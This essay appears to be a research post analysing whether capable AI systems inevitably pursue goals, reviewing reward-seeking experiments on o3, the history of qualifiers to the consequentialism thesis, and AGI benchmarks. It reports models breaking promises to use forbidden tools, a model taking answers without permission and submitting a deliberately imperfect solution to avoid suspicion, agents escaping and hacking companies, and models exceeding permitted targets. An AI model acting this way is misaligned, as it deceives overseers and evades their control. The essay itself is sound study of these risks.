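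*The Hot Mess of AI* also says little about goals that training instils by mistake. It suggests that the objectives in its tasks were close to the intended ones. It also raises the concern that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and the other kinds of error shrink, so a very capable model would consistently pursue the wrong goal.

### A goal of the model's own

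To find out whether a model has a goal of its own, researchers need a case where that goal conflicts with the model's instructions. The best-studied candidate for such a goal is reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do the task well, or to do whatever it predicts will score well. These look the same as long as the grader gives good work high scores.

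Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies write different code, each in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers used training instead of stating the preference in a prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

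They applied the method at several points in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions that had received no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their preferences changed much less when the choice was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient in general.

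A further test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

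The late version often explained this choice in its written reasoning. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to flatter one particular authority. They report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, that the method identified the right authority for every model on a set of short programming tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a model that others had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original model.

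This is good evidence for Soares's claim about targets. OpenAI did not want o3 to put the grader's opinion above a promise, but training pushed it that way. The experiment is weaker evidence for his claim about persistence, because it measures whose preference a model follows, not how many obstacles it will overcome. A model can write code in a certain style to please a grader without having a plan that outlasts the task. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

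The promise test also shows why the amount of misbehaviour is a poor guide to a model's goals. When they thought the grader valued honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time and the early version 24%. Someone who saw only these rates might think the late version more trustworthy. Frequent cheating can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without any thought of a grader. A developer's report that a new model misbehaves less than the last one is good news about its behaviour, but the model could have either better goals or a better idea of what its graders are looking for.

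Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos that is more revealing than a count. The model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect one would look suspicious if anyone checked. It chose an action for the effect it expected on people's beliefs, which is consequentialist cognition by definition. But one incident can't establish a trend, and the model may have had no goals beyond that task.

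### Long tasks or varied training

Christiano made a rival prediction in 2023. He agreed that more powerful AIs will probably want more, but he didn't think this would be mainly because they are good at long tasks. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different situations is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. He added that every new language model provides evidence about this. The trend in o3 fits his prediction at least as well as Soares's, because it showed up even in short-term matters such as coding style.

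Christiano's view now has some theoretical support. Suppose that training uses 1,000 kinds of task and each has its own trick for getting a high score. Training reinforces each trick on only one kind of task, but it can reinforce reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, on all of them. Reward-seeking can therefore win even if it is rare at first. *Physics of RL* works this out in a toy mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and making it ten times rarer multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

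Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and the co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that experiments with several training set-ups and models support it.

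*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly something shows a trait, w is how many copies it leaves and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term describes selection, and the other term describes changes in the trait during copying. In a language model, answers take the place of organisms, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The experiment trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features of the model's internal activity. It measured these features at the network's 12th layer and let training alter only later layers, so the same text always produced the same measurement and only selection could change the average. Over 20 training steps, a feature's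 initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become more or less common, though not exactly by how much. A trait that tends to occur in high-scoring answers can therefore spread even if nobody rewards the trait itself.

It is still unclear how general the effect in o3 is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blog post by vigji, reports that the effect did not replicate when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had less training or less varied training than o3, in which case theories like Christiano's would predict a smaller effect. But that explanation should count for little until somebody tests it, because a defender of these theories could use it to dismiss any failed replication.

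An experiment could separate Christiano's explanation from Soares's. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on many kinds of short task and the other on a few kinds of long task with unexpected obstacles. Christiano's view implies that the copy with varied training will focus more on its grader. Soares's implies that the copy trained on long tasks will be more persistent, including towards unfamiliar goals. The researchers could then ask the copy trained on long tasks to abandon a task halfway through. If it worked round every other obstacle but stopped when asked, Soares would be right about persistence but wrong about what happens when people try to stop the model.

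## What was said before and after narrow systems succeeded

Ngo wanted to know what the theory had predicted in advance. A related question is easier to answer from documents: which qualifiers had proponents written down before the systems that seem to need them? Four successes matter most:

- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.
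- OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.
- DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo search through possible moves and pick one for its predicted results, so they fit the consequentialism thesis. They count only against the idea that a superhuman consequentialist must be dangerous. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are harder to reconcile with the thesis, because neither seems to choose its outputs for their effects. Limiting the thesis to general capability clearly excludes AlphaFold 2, which does one thing, but GPT-3 is a harder case because it could do a bit of almost everything.

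It also matters whether a qualifier limits the claim or only names the subject. A vet who writes about the diseases of old dogs hasn't claimed that puppies never get them. Similarly, an author who writes about "advanced AI" may only be naming a subject, so defenders can't later cite the phrase as proof that the author had exempted narrow systems. They need a text in which the author limits the claim.

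### Generality before AlphaFold 2

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the first papers to argue that AIs with harmless goals could be dangerous. He wrote that certain drives, such as protecting oneself and acquiring resources, will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". That phrase limits the claim, but he didn't say how advanced a system must be. His opening example is some of the best evidence against the defenders. He argued that unless its designers took special care, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. Chess is a very narrow task, and Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov eleven years earlier without doing any of this. Omohundro may have been imagining a robot that knows about off-switches and computer networks, but he didn't state that condition.

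Omohundro also assumed what the consequentialism thesis is supposed to establish. He defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. AlphaFold 2 isn't an AI by this definition, so it isn't a counterexample to his argument. But for the same reason, we can't learn from his paper whether a system that does superb science will have goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that agents with almost any final goal will pursue similar intermediate goals if they have "a sufficient level of intelligence". By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so here too intelligence is connected to consequentialist cognition by definition. He also wrote that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which intermediate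 goals would be useful. This claim, which resembles Soares's later view, is about degree and sets no threshold.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He noted that the chess program Deep Fritz therefore doesn't qualify. But when he discussed AIs that people use as tools, he warned that software that searches for solutions by sufficiently sophisticated methods may start to manage its own search intelligently and come to seem more like an agent. He didn't limit this warning to software that works in many domains.

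Yudkowsky wrote about generality earlier and more clearly. In his October 2008 blog post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he asked whether Deep Blue was intelligent and compared it to bees and beavers, a comparison he later reused on Arbital. Like them, Deep Blue never left the domain it was made for. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to optimise efficiently across domains.

The post came eleven years after Deep Blue, which it excludes by name, and twelve years before AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky could therefore have chosen the condition to exclude chess programs, but not to exclude AlphaFold 2. However, the post is about which systems to call intelligent, and it contains no claim about when a system will start choosing actions for their consequences.

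Yudkowsky came closer to such a claim in 2012, when Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between agents and tools. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that June that a tool able to plan in general would still have to search through possible plans and rank them, and that people couldn't check its plans as easily as they check a driving route. He didn't claim that Google Maps had goals or was dangerous. This is a real limit on the thesis, because he treated a useful program with no apparent goals as harmless and attributed the danger to general planning.

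The articles on Arbital make the limit explicit, though they are harder to date. *Advanced agent properties* lists chess, Go and Atari video games as things current narrow AIs can do, and treats protein structure prediction as a future problem. DeepMind first showed a program learning Atari games in 2013, and development of the website stopped in 2017. So the article must be older than AlphaFold 2 and is almost certainly older than GPT-3, but it may have been written after AlphaGo's victory. It also gives a reason for the limit. To escape onto the internet, an AI would have to connect facts about its own memory chips, phone signals, computer networks and the people who might notice, so this kind of planning "probably requires generality".

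A passage in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* has a wider scope. Yudkowsky worried there that consequentialism might be the default result of optimising "anything" hard enough, and DeepMind optimised AlphaFold 2 very hard. In the next paragraph he narrowed this to cases where the answers come from a space general enough that some of the most effective ones involve consequentialist reasoning. It isn't obvious that this exempts AlphaFold 2, since a large neural network can carry out many procedures. But Yudkowsky presented the idea as a worry and qualified it with "to some extent". He also suggested that people might not get an advanced enough AI "sufficiently early" without consequentialism somewhere inside it. He was therefore making a claim about the order in which kinds of AI would arrive years before Ngo questioned him about it.

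Defenders are therefore right that the thesis was limited to general systems before AlphaFold 2 succeeded. Yudkowsky had limited it to general planners by 2012 and explained why within a few years. But Omohundro's example of a chess robot suggests that not everyone who warned about goal-directed AI had this limit in mind.

### Protein folding as a feat for a superintelligence

A critic could still win this part of the argument by showing that proponents had expected protein folding to require general intelligence. The obvious place to look is Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines a superintelligence whose only connection to the physical world is the internet. It solves protein folding well enough to design proteins with specific chemical functions, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, and persuades or pays somebody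 to mix the results. The proteins then assemble into a primitive nanotechnology, which builds a more advanced version.

Yudkowsky returned to this in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from early September 2021. He recalled that people had doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that AlphaFold 2 had solved it "far below the level of superintelligence". He considered himself vindicated, but admitted he had forecast only that a superintelligence would be enough, "not the exact level where it became possible".

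AlphaFold 2 doesn't refute a forecast of this kind. Someone who says a crane can lift a piano isn't denying that four people can. But the forecast also didn't help anyone judge how little intelligence would be enough, which is what the dispute over narrow systems is about.

Yudkowsky's reasons supported a much stronger forecast than the one he made. In the 2021 chat he mentioned that humans could already make useful suggestions in the search for protein shapes. He also argued that evolution could not have kept finding new proteins unless folding had a lot of regularity, and that people can usually exploit such regularity. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* gives the same argument with one more step: given enough data and computing power, machine learning should be able to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. This argument implies that a narrow program would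 be enough, since no step requires an AI that understands the internet or can plan a trip to the supermarket.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion in 2008. If he had, he would have made a striking prediction about narrow AI and shown that he could tell in advance which hard problems need generality. In a conversation later in 2021, Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AIs would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind?" He explained that his view of the future lets him know such things only in rare flashes of predictability.

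This answer weakens the defence without refuting it. A condition can be sound even if the person who states it doesn't know which cases meet it. Yudkowsky had said that the thesis applied to general systems, but not whether protein folding required one. He hadn't ruled out a narrow solution either, since he allowed in *Advanced agent properties* that an AI might get from protein structure to nanotechnology whatever its other abilities.

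Douglas Hofstadter, who was not a proponent of the consequentialism thesis, speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong. Yudkowsky never made such a testable claim about protein folding. Soares came closer in 2021, in comments that serve as a preface to the September chat. He expected theorem proving and computer programming, if an AI did them really well, to be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Events can count against that claim because it connects two recognisable achievements to generality.

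People also disagree about how much of the problem AlphaFold 2 solved. A reader of the transcript pointed out that it relies on the sequences of related proteins, which somebody inventing a protein from scratch may not have. The reply was that AlphaFold 2 had indeed not solved the whole problem, and that general nanotechnology based on proteins did not exist yet because nobody could tell it what a protein should do and get back one that did it among all the other chemicals in a wet environment.

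The 2008 scenario also requires this. AlphaFold 2 answered the critics Yudkowsky recalls in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, who had suggested that predicting protein shapes might take planet-sized supercomputers. It did not show that the later steps are possible, or that they need anything more general than a better version of the same kind of program. Narrow programs have since made progress on design, so they have now done part of the second step as well as the first. For example, in 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which can design new proteins that bind to a chosen target.

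### GPT-3 and the word "deep"

GPT-3 is a harder case for the generality qualifier than AlphaFold 2. It could translate, answer questions about history, write simple programs and pick up a new task from a few examples, but it did not behave much like an agent. If a general system is one that can work in many domains, including some that its developers never prepared it for, GPT-3 was at least modestly general.

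Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 relied on shallow patterns. In a later conversation he conceded that it had a real advantage over people in breadth, but said that the breadth didn't amount to much without depth. He also described a selection effect. If AI manages a task earlier than people expected, the most likely reason is that the task needed less deep thought than they had supposed. He thought this had happened with Go. In his opinion, AlphaGo probably thought more deeply than Deep Blue, but not nearly as deeply as Hofstadter would have expected of a Go champion.

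This has some merit, because the first hard-looking tasks that AI systems manage will tend to be the ones that were easier than they looked. But Yudkowsky himself noticed that it resembles an old complaint among AI researchers, that whatever a computer learns to do stops counting as intelligence. If we call a task shallow because a system without goals has done it, no such system can ever count against the thesis, so we would need to decide which tasks are shallow before seeing which ones such systems can do.

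The distinction between deep and shallow also came late. Yudkowsky relied on it in September 2021, sixteen months after GPT-3 appeared, and neither his 2008 post nor the two Arbital articles use it to limit the thesis. A defender could reply that he defined intelligence as optimising across domains, not as breadth alone, and that GPT-3 only predicted text. That is a fair reading of the 2008 post, but it would make the claim that all such systems are consequentialist nearly true by definition, because a system that optimises across domains is already much like a cross-domain consequentialist.

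The generality qualifier can therefore mean three things, each with a different problem. If it means breadth, Yudkowsky stated it early, but GPT-3 looks like an exception to the thesis. If it means optimising across domains, he stated it early and GPT-3 is no exception, but the thesis loses most of its content. If it means having deep patterns of thought, the thesis keeps its content and GPT-3 is again no exception, but the qualifier appeared only after GPT-3 did.

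Yudkowsky had a further reason in 2021 for setting GPT-3 aside. He observed that AlphaZero and MuZero, two of DeepMind's game-playing programs, get better when they can use more computing power as they run, and he thought the same was true of AlphaFold 2. GPT-3 did not, so he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero. This difference has since mostly disappeared. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and its results improved the longer it worked on a question.

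### Pivotal acts

The idea of a pivotal achievement is older than AlphaFold 2, but Yudkowsky first used it on Arbital to help readers judge which uses of AI would make a lasting difference to the world, rather than to limit the thesis. *Advanced agent properties*, also on Arbital, counts an AI as advanced if it has enough engineering skill to reach something like molecular nanotechnology, whether or not it is general. This criterion adds to the class of AIs to worry about without removing any.

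In *Consequentialist cognition*, Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument that safe AIs are too weak to matter. He considered two proposals for avoiding consequentialism: an AI that only answers questions, and an AI that only imitates a person. He replied that people would ask the first for plans and then carry them out, while the second would have to represent a person's planning somewhere inside itself. Attempts to remove the danger might therefore run into "an unresolvable safety-usefulness tradeoff". But "useful" is a much lower bar than "pivotal". AlphaFold 2 is very useful, and biologists all over the world rely on it.

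By 2021 the bar for capability had risen. In the September chat, an anonymous participant suggested using AI only on well-specified problems, with human reviewers who approve each action only after they understand why it is good. The participant admitted that this wouldn't work for a superintelligence, but said it might give people time to study weaker systems. Yudkowsky answered that people can do plenty of things with AIs too weak to fool them, such as generating pictures of cats, but that none of these things "is powerful enough to save the world".

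*AGI Ruin* (2022) turns this reply into a general claim: "There are no pivotal weak uses." That is the wording now on MIRI's website; the original had "acts" instead of "uses". Yudkowsky argues that stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes great power. People can't do it now, so they would need a system that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and he thinks such a system can't be safe merely because it is weak. He adds that it is easy to find a harmless object if it doesn't have to do anything useful.

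AlphaFold 2 is a problem for one step of this argument, even though nobody thinks it is pivotal. It does what biologists had tried and failed to do for decades, and it is about as safe as the sponge. So an AI can go far beyond people in one respect without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky therefore needs his separate argument that a pivotal AI must cope with situations far outside its training, which means the pivotal qualifier depends on something like the generality qualifier.

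Before AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky already had the concept of a pivotal achievement and had argued that safety and usefulness conflict. As far as these texts show, he began using the concept to dismiss safe narrow systems only afterwards. I would not call this moving the goalposts, since he was answering people who hoped to save the world with weak AI, and for them it matters whether weak AI could do that. But replying that AlphaFold 2 can't save the world doesn't answer a critic who says the system casts doubt on the consequentialism thesis.

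### Long tasks

Soares proposed the newest qualifier, the long-horizon one, in November 2023 to explain why chatbots didn't seem to want anything. Few older texts contain anything like it. When Bostrom explained in 2012 why an AI would try to survive, he assumed that its final goal "extends some way into the future". But that is a condition on the AI's goal, and a system can have a distant goal and still be very bad at long tasks.

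In 2021 it was Ngo, the critic of the thesis, who stressed long tasks. He said that running a company takes long-term memory and coherence over long periods, while mathematics is much more like recognising patterns. He was arguing that AIs might become excellent scientists before they became dangerous. Two years later Soares used a similar observation to defend the thesis.

Soares added his qualifier after the systems that prompted it had appeared, but it is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can measure how persistent a model is and how long a task it can finish. Since it exposes the thesis to new evidence, it is better than an earlier qualifier that doesn't.

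By 2025, nearly everything proponents wrote included some limit on scope. In *The Problem*, MIRI claims that superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented, and defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is likewise about minds that outdo every human at almost every kind of prediction and steering. On their own, these definitions only specify the kind of AI under discussion. But in its 2025 note on medicine, MIRI explicitly says that some scientific AIs could be narrow and weak enough to be safe, so its position on systems like AlphaFold 2 is no longer in doubt.

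| Date | Text | Qualifier | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | "Sufficiently advanced" | Limits the claim at an unstated level, with a chess robot as the example |
| October 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* | Works across domains | Defines intelligence so as to exclude Deep Blue |
| 2012 | Bostrom | "A sufficient level of intelligence" | Limits a claim about agents, with planning skill built into "intelligence" |
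| June 2012 | Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky | General planning | Limits the thesis |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | "Virtually all domains" | Describes the subject |
| Mid-2010s | Arbital | General, or capable of something pivotal | Limits the thesis, but either is enough |
| *2020* | *GPT-3 (May) and AlphaFold 2 (November)* | | |
| September 2021 | Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo | Deep patterns | Limits the thesis and excuses GPT-3 |
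| June 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Pivotal | Sets aside safe systems as too weak to matter |
| November 2023 | Soares's post on long tasks | Long-horizon | Replaces the threshold with a correlation |
| 2025 | *The Problem* | Surpasses humans in all capacities | Describes the subject |

### When narrow systems count as evidence

Since 2020, proponents have often cited narrow systems, but as evidence for other parts of their case. Yudkowsky begins the list in *AGI Ruin* with AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He uses it to argue that human ability will not be a ceiling for AGI. In *The Problem*, MIRI points to board games and protein structure prediction, where AIs spent little or no time at the level of the best professionals before far surpassing them. Soares, in his 2021 comments, listed image recognition, Go and the video game StarCraft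 among the things that people had once said AI couldn't do. He took AI's success at them as a sign that AGI might be close.

There may be a good reason to treat AlphaFold 2 as evidence of how fast a general AI will overtake people but not of whether it will have goals. Whatever they are working on, computers are faster than brains and easier to copy, so their speed of improvement could easily carry over from narrow systems to general ones. The argument from hard problems to general ability gives a reason to think that the absence of goals will not carry over, but that reason is what is in dispute. Someone who doubts it should count narrow systems as weak evidence both that AI will overtake people quickly and that it can do so without having goals.

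A similar choice arises with the general systems of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These agents were far more general than AlphaFold 2, but none of them had performed a pivotal act. On a strict reading of the capability-threshold qualifier, their behaviour therefore doesn't test the thesis. Anyone who counts it as evidence for the thesis has given up that reading, and must also count it as evidence against the thesis when equally capable agents finish long tasks without behaving this way.

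## Whether the threshold can be located before it is crossed

The agents of 2026 can be evidence for or against the restricted thesis only if people can tell whether those agents are above the threshold. To be fair to both sides, people must be able to tell this without first checking whether an agent pursues goals or waiting to see what it does to the world. A threshold of "general" capability can meet this requirement, but only if someone defines "general", while a threshold of "pivotal" capability cannot meet it.

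### Why "pivotal" suits a plan but not a test

An act is pivotal because of its effect on the world, so no system counts as pivotal AI until it has had such an effect. Until one does, the claim that all pivotal systems are consequentialist applies to no existing system, so no existing system can be a counterexample.

For a plan of action, this is the right definition. People who want to prevent a catastrophe have to start from the result they need, and even a clever tool is no use to them if it can't produce that result. Arbital takes a similar view of the phrase "sufficiently advanced", saying that it doesn't matter whether philosophers would call a program intelligent if it is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy. The same article says it is not defining observational thresholds for when society should start thinking about a problem, because people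 may need to have solved the problem by the time an AI reaches the threshold.

A theory of cognition needs a different kind of definition, because two systems that think in exactly the same way should fall on the same side of the line. Suppose an AI melts every GPU in the world before any other developer has a dangerous system. An exact copy in another world does the same a year later, after a rival's AI has escaped to other hardware. The original has performed a pivotal act and the copy hasn't, although they think in the same way.

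A defender could define the threshold by what a system can do, whether or not it has done it yet. Engineers can tell that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes before a lorry crosses it because they have measured the strength of steel and seen many other bridges. Nobody has comparable knowledge about pivotal acts. The best substitute is a list of named tasks, such as Arbital's route from predicting protein structures to designing proteins and then to molecular nanotechnology. People can check whether an AI has done a named task, but a narrow program might also do it, and narrow programs have already done part of that list. Defenders can therefore avoid the risk of a counterexample only by choosing a threshold that nobody can observe.

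Another problem with "sufficiently advanced" is that Arbital's list of properties that can make an AI advanced includes consequentialism itself. If a system qualifies by being consequentialist, the claim that it will be consequentialist is true by definition. Other properties on the list, such as the ability to learn domains that the developers didn't build in, don't have this problem. One reader of the article guessed that the term was left imprecise so that people wouldn't take precautions too late, but added that a list of sufficient conditions would serve the same purpose.

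### Measuring generality

Generality is separate from how good a system is at any one thing. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist George Musser contrasted pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Several groups have tried to make generality measurable.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Omohundro, who described the self-protecting chess robot in 2008, is one of its 33 co-authors. The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, taken from a theory that psychologists developed from abilities that vary together in human test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in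 reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

This is a real threshold, because anyone can give a new model the same kinds of test. But it isn't fully independent of the thesis, because planning is one of five abilities in the reasoning domain. The overlap is small enough that researchers could leave planning out of the score, then check whether models that score higher on everything else also plan more.

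The choice of weights matters more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half its generality score to sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude. An AI with perfect cognitive abilities and no body would score 100% on their scale and 50% on the LAPITHS scale. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because strength in one domain can hide failure in another. If we multiplied the ten domain scores instead of adding them, for example, GPT-5's inability to store memories would reduce its total to zero.

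*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a single total. The tests would be private and checked by an independent group. One faculty, executive functions, consists of abilities that help with goal-directed behaviour, so a system that does well on all ten must be able to plan. But the tests would measure only what a system can do, leaving what it tends to do for other tests. This would let researchers identify a highly general AI that can pursue goals when asked but has none of its own. Researchers can't yet place real systems accurately on most of the scale because they lack good tests for areas such as learning and attention.

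*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced the division between narrow and general with five degrees of generality. A system at the highest degree can do every human cognitive task. The survey follows an earlier Google DeepMind scheme in classing protein structure prediction as narrow, so AlphaFold 2 is easy to classify.

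ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI, defines AGI by learning rather than range, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when software preserved its reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%.

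ARC-AGI-3 shows that people can fix a threshold for learning before any AI crosses it. But planning is one of the four abilities it is meant to measure, so a high score nearly guarantees consequentialist cognition. The older ARC-AGI-2, which uses still puzzles, is more independent of such cognition. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. However, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size. A small, specialized network can therefore earn part of a score that is meant to show generality.

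### The complaint about shifting definitions

These measures can disagree about the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, while those based on psychological tests or on learning new skills did not. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might get different verdicts, but better models won't settle whether AGI should be defined by performance or by learning.

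In a 2026 post, the independent researcher Longmire argued that the shifting definitions of AGI are a sign of degeneration in Lakatos's sense, because each change accommodated a failure and predicted nothing new. The forum LessWrong rejected the post because of its AI-assisted writing. By Longmire's account, AGI meant human-level ability across cognitive domains before 2020, with Turing's conversation test as the benchmark. When language models could hold a conversation but reasoned badly, researchers turned to levels of capability. OpenAI adopted an economic definition, and by 2026 some academics were saying that AGI had arrived, under a definition that left out agency and autonomy.

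The history is useful, but it doesn't support the verdict. Lakatos judged series of theories with a shared hard core, whereas these definitions come from companies, psychologists and puzzle-setters who are trying to measure different things. The requirements have also risen at times. Musser notes that researchers used to redraw the boundary after each success to keep machines outside it, and that AI companies now try to erase it. Longmire cited scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that AI would plateau on truly novel tasks, but the best models now score above 90%.

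A narrower version of the complaint does apply to the consequentialism thesis. If its defenders can switch between definitions of "general" after seeing how a system behaves, they can always exclude a case that counts against the thesis. The move from defining "general" by breadth to defining it by depth after GPT-3 carries this risk. The definition without agency, which Longmire considers empty, would allow a good test of the thesis, because a system could meet it without being a consequentialist.

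### Four systems and three thresholds

To see how much depends on the choice, suppose that we fix the threshold in three ways and keep it there:

- Learning: the system can master domains that it never trained on.
- Expert work: the system matches experts across most cognitive work.
- Pivotal: the system can perform a pivotal act.

We can then sort AlphaFold 2, a chess engine such as Stockfish, GPT-3, and a late-2026 frontier agent such as GPT-6 Astra.

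| Threshold | AlphaFold 2 | Chess engine | GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra | What the thesis forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Below | Below | Depends on how much learning we require | Above | A non-consequentialist that masters unfamiliar domains |
| Expert work | Below | Below | Below | Borderline | A non-consequentialist that can do most experts' work |
| Pivotal | Below | Below | Below | No evidence that it is above | Nothing that anyone can check yet |

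AlphaFold 2 is below every threshold, so it doesn't contradict the restricted thesis. The chess engine is a consequentialist, but it doesn't contradict the thesis either, since the thesis doesn't require systems below the threshold to lack goals.

Whether GPT-3 counts as general depends on how the threshold is worded. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AI became general when it acquired language, because people could then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. GPT-3 passes the learning threshold, and looks like a counterexample, if picking up a task from a few examples is enough. It almost certainly fails if the system has to learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, given that GPT-5.5 scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Either version is reasonable, but a defender of the thesis has to choose one before checking whether GPT-3 has goals.

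GPT-6 Astra passes even the strict version, and it behaved as the thesis predicts. It wrote ordered plans for its moves. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it built maze solvers and checked its predictions against what happened. This is consequentialist cognition, at least within the games, but it only weakly supports the thesis because a player could hardly have done well without planning.

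The learning threshold also makes it possible to test the step from consequentialism to danger. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the closed environment where it ran code. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a family that scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This doesn't refute the thesis, because Astra may have better goals or may only be better at recognising tests. But defenders of the thesis have to explain the result if they adopt the learning threshold, though not if they adopt the pivotal one.

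Astra is harder to place on expert work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI is here, but gave no definition. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set a clearer standard in advance, under which an AI should complete at least eight of ten very different tasks, though one can dispute their choice of tasks.

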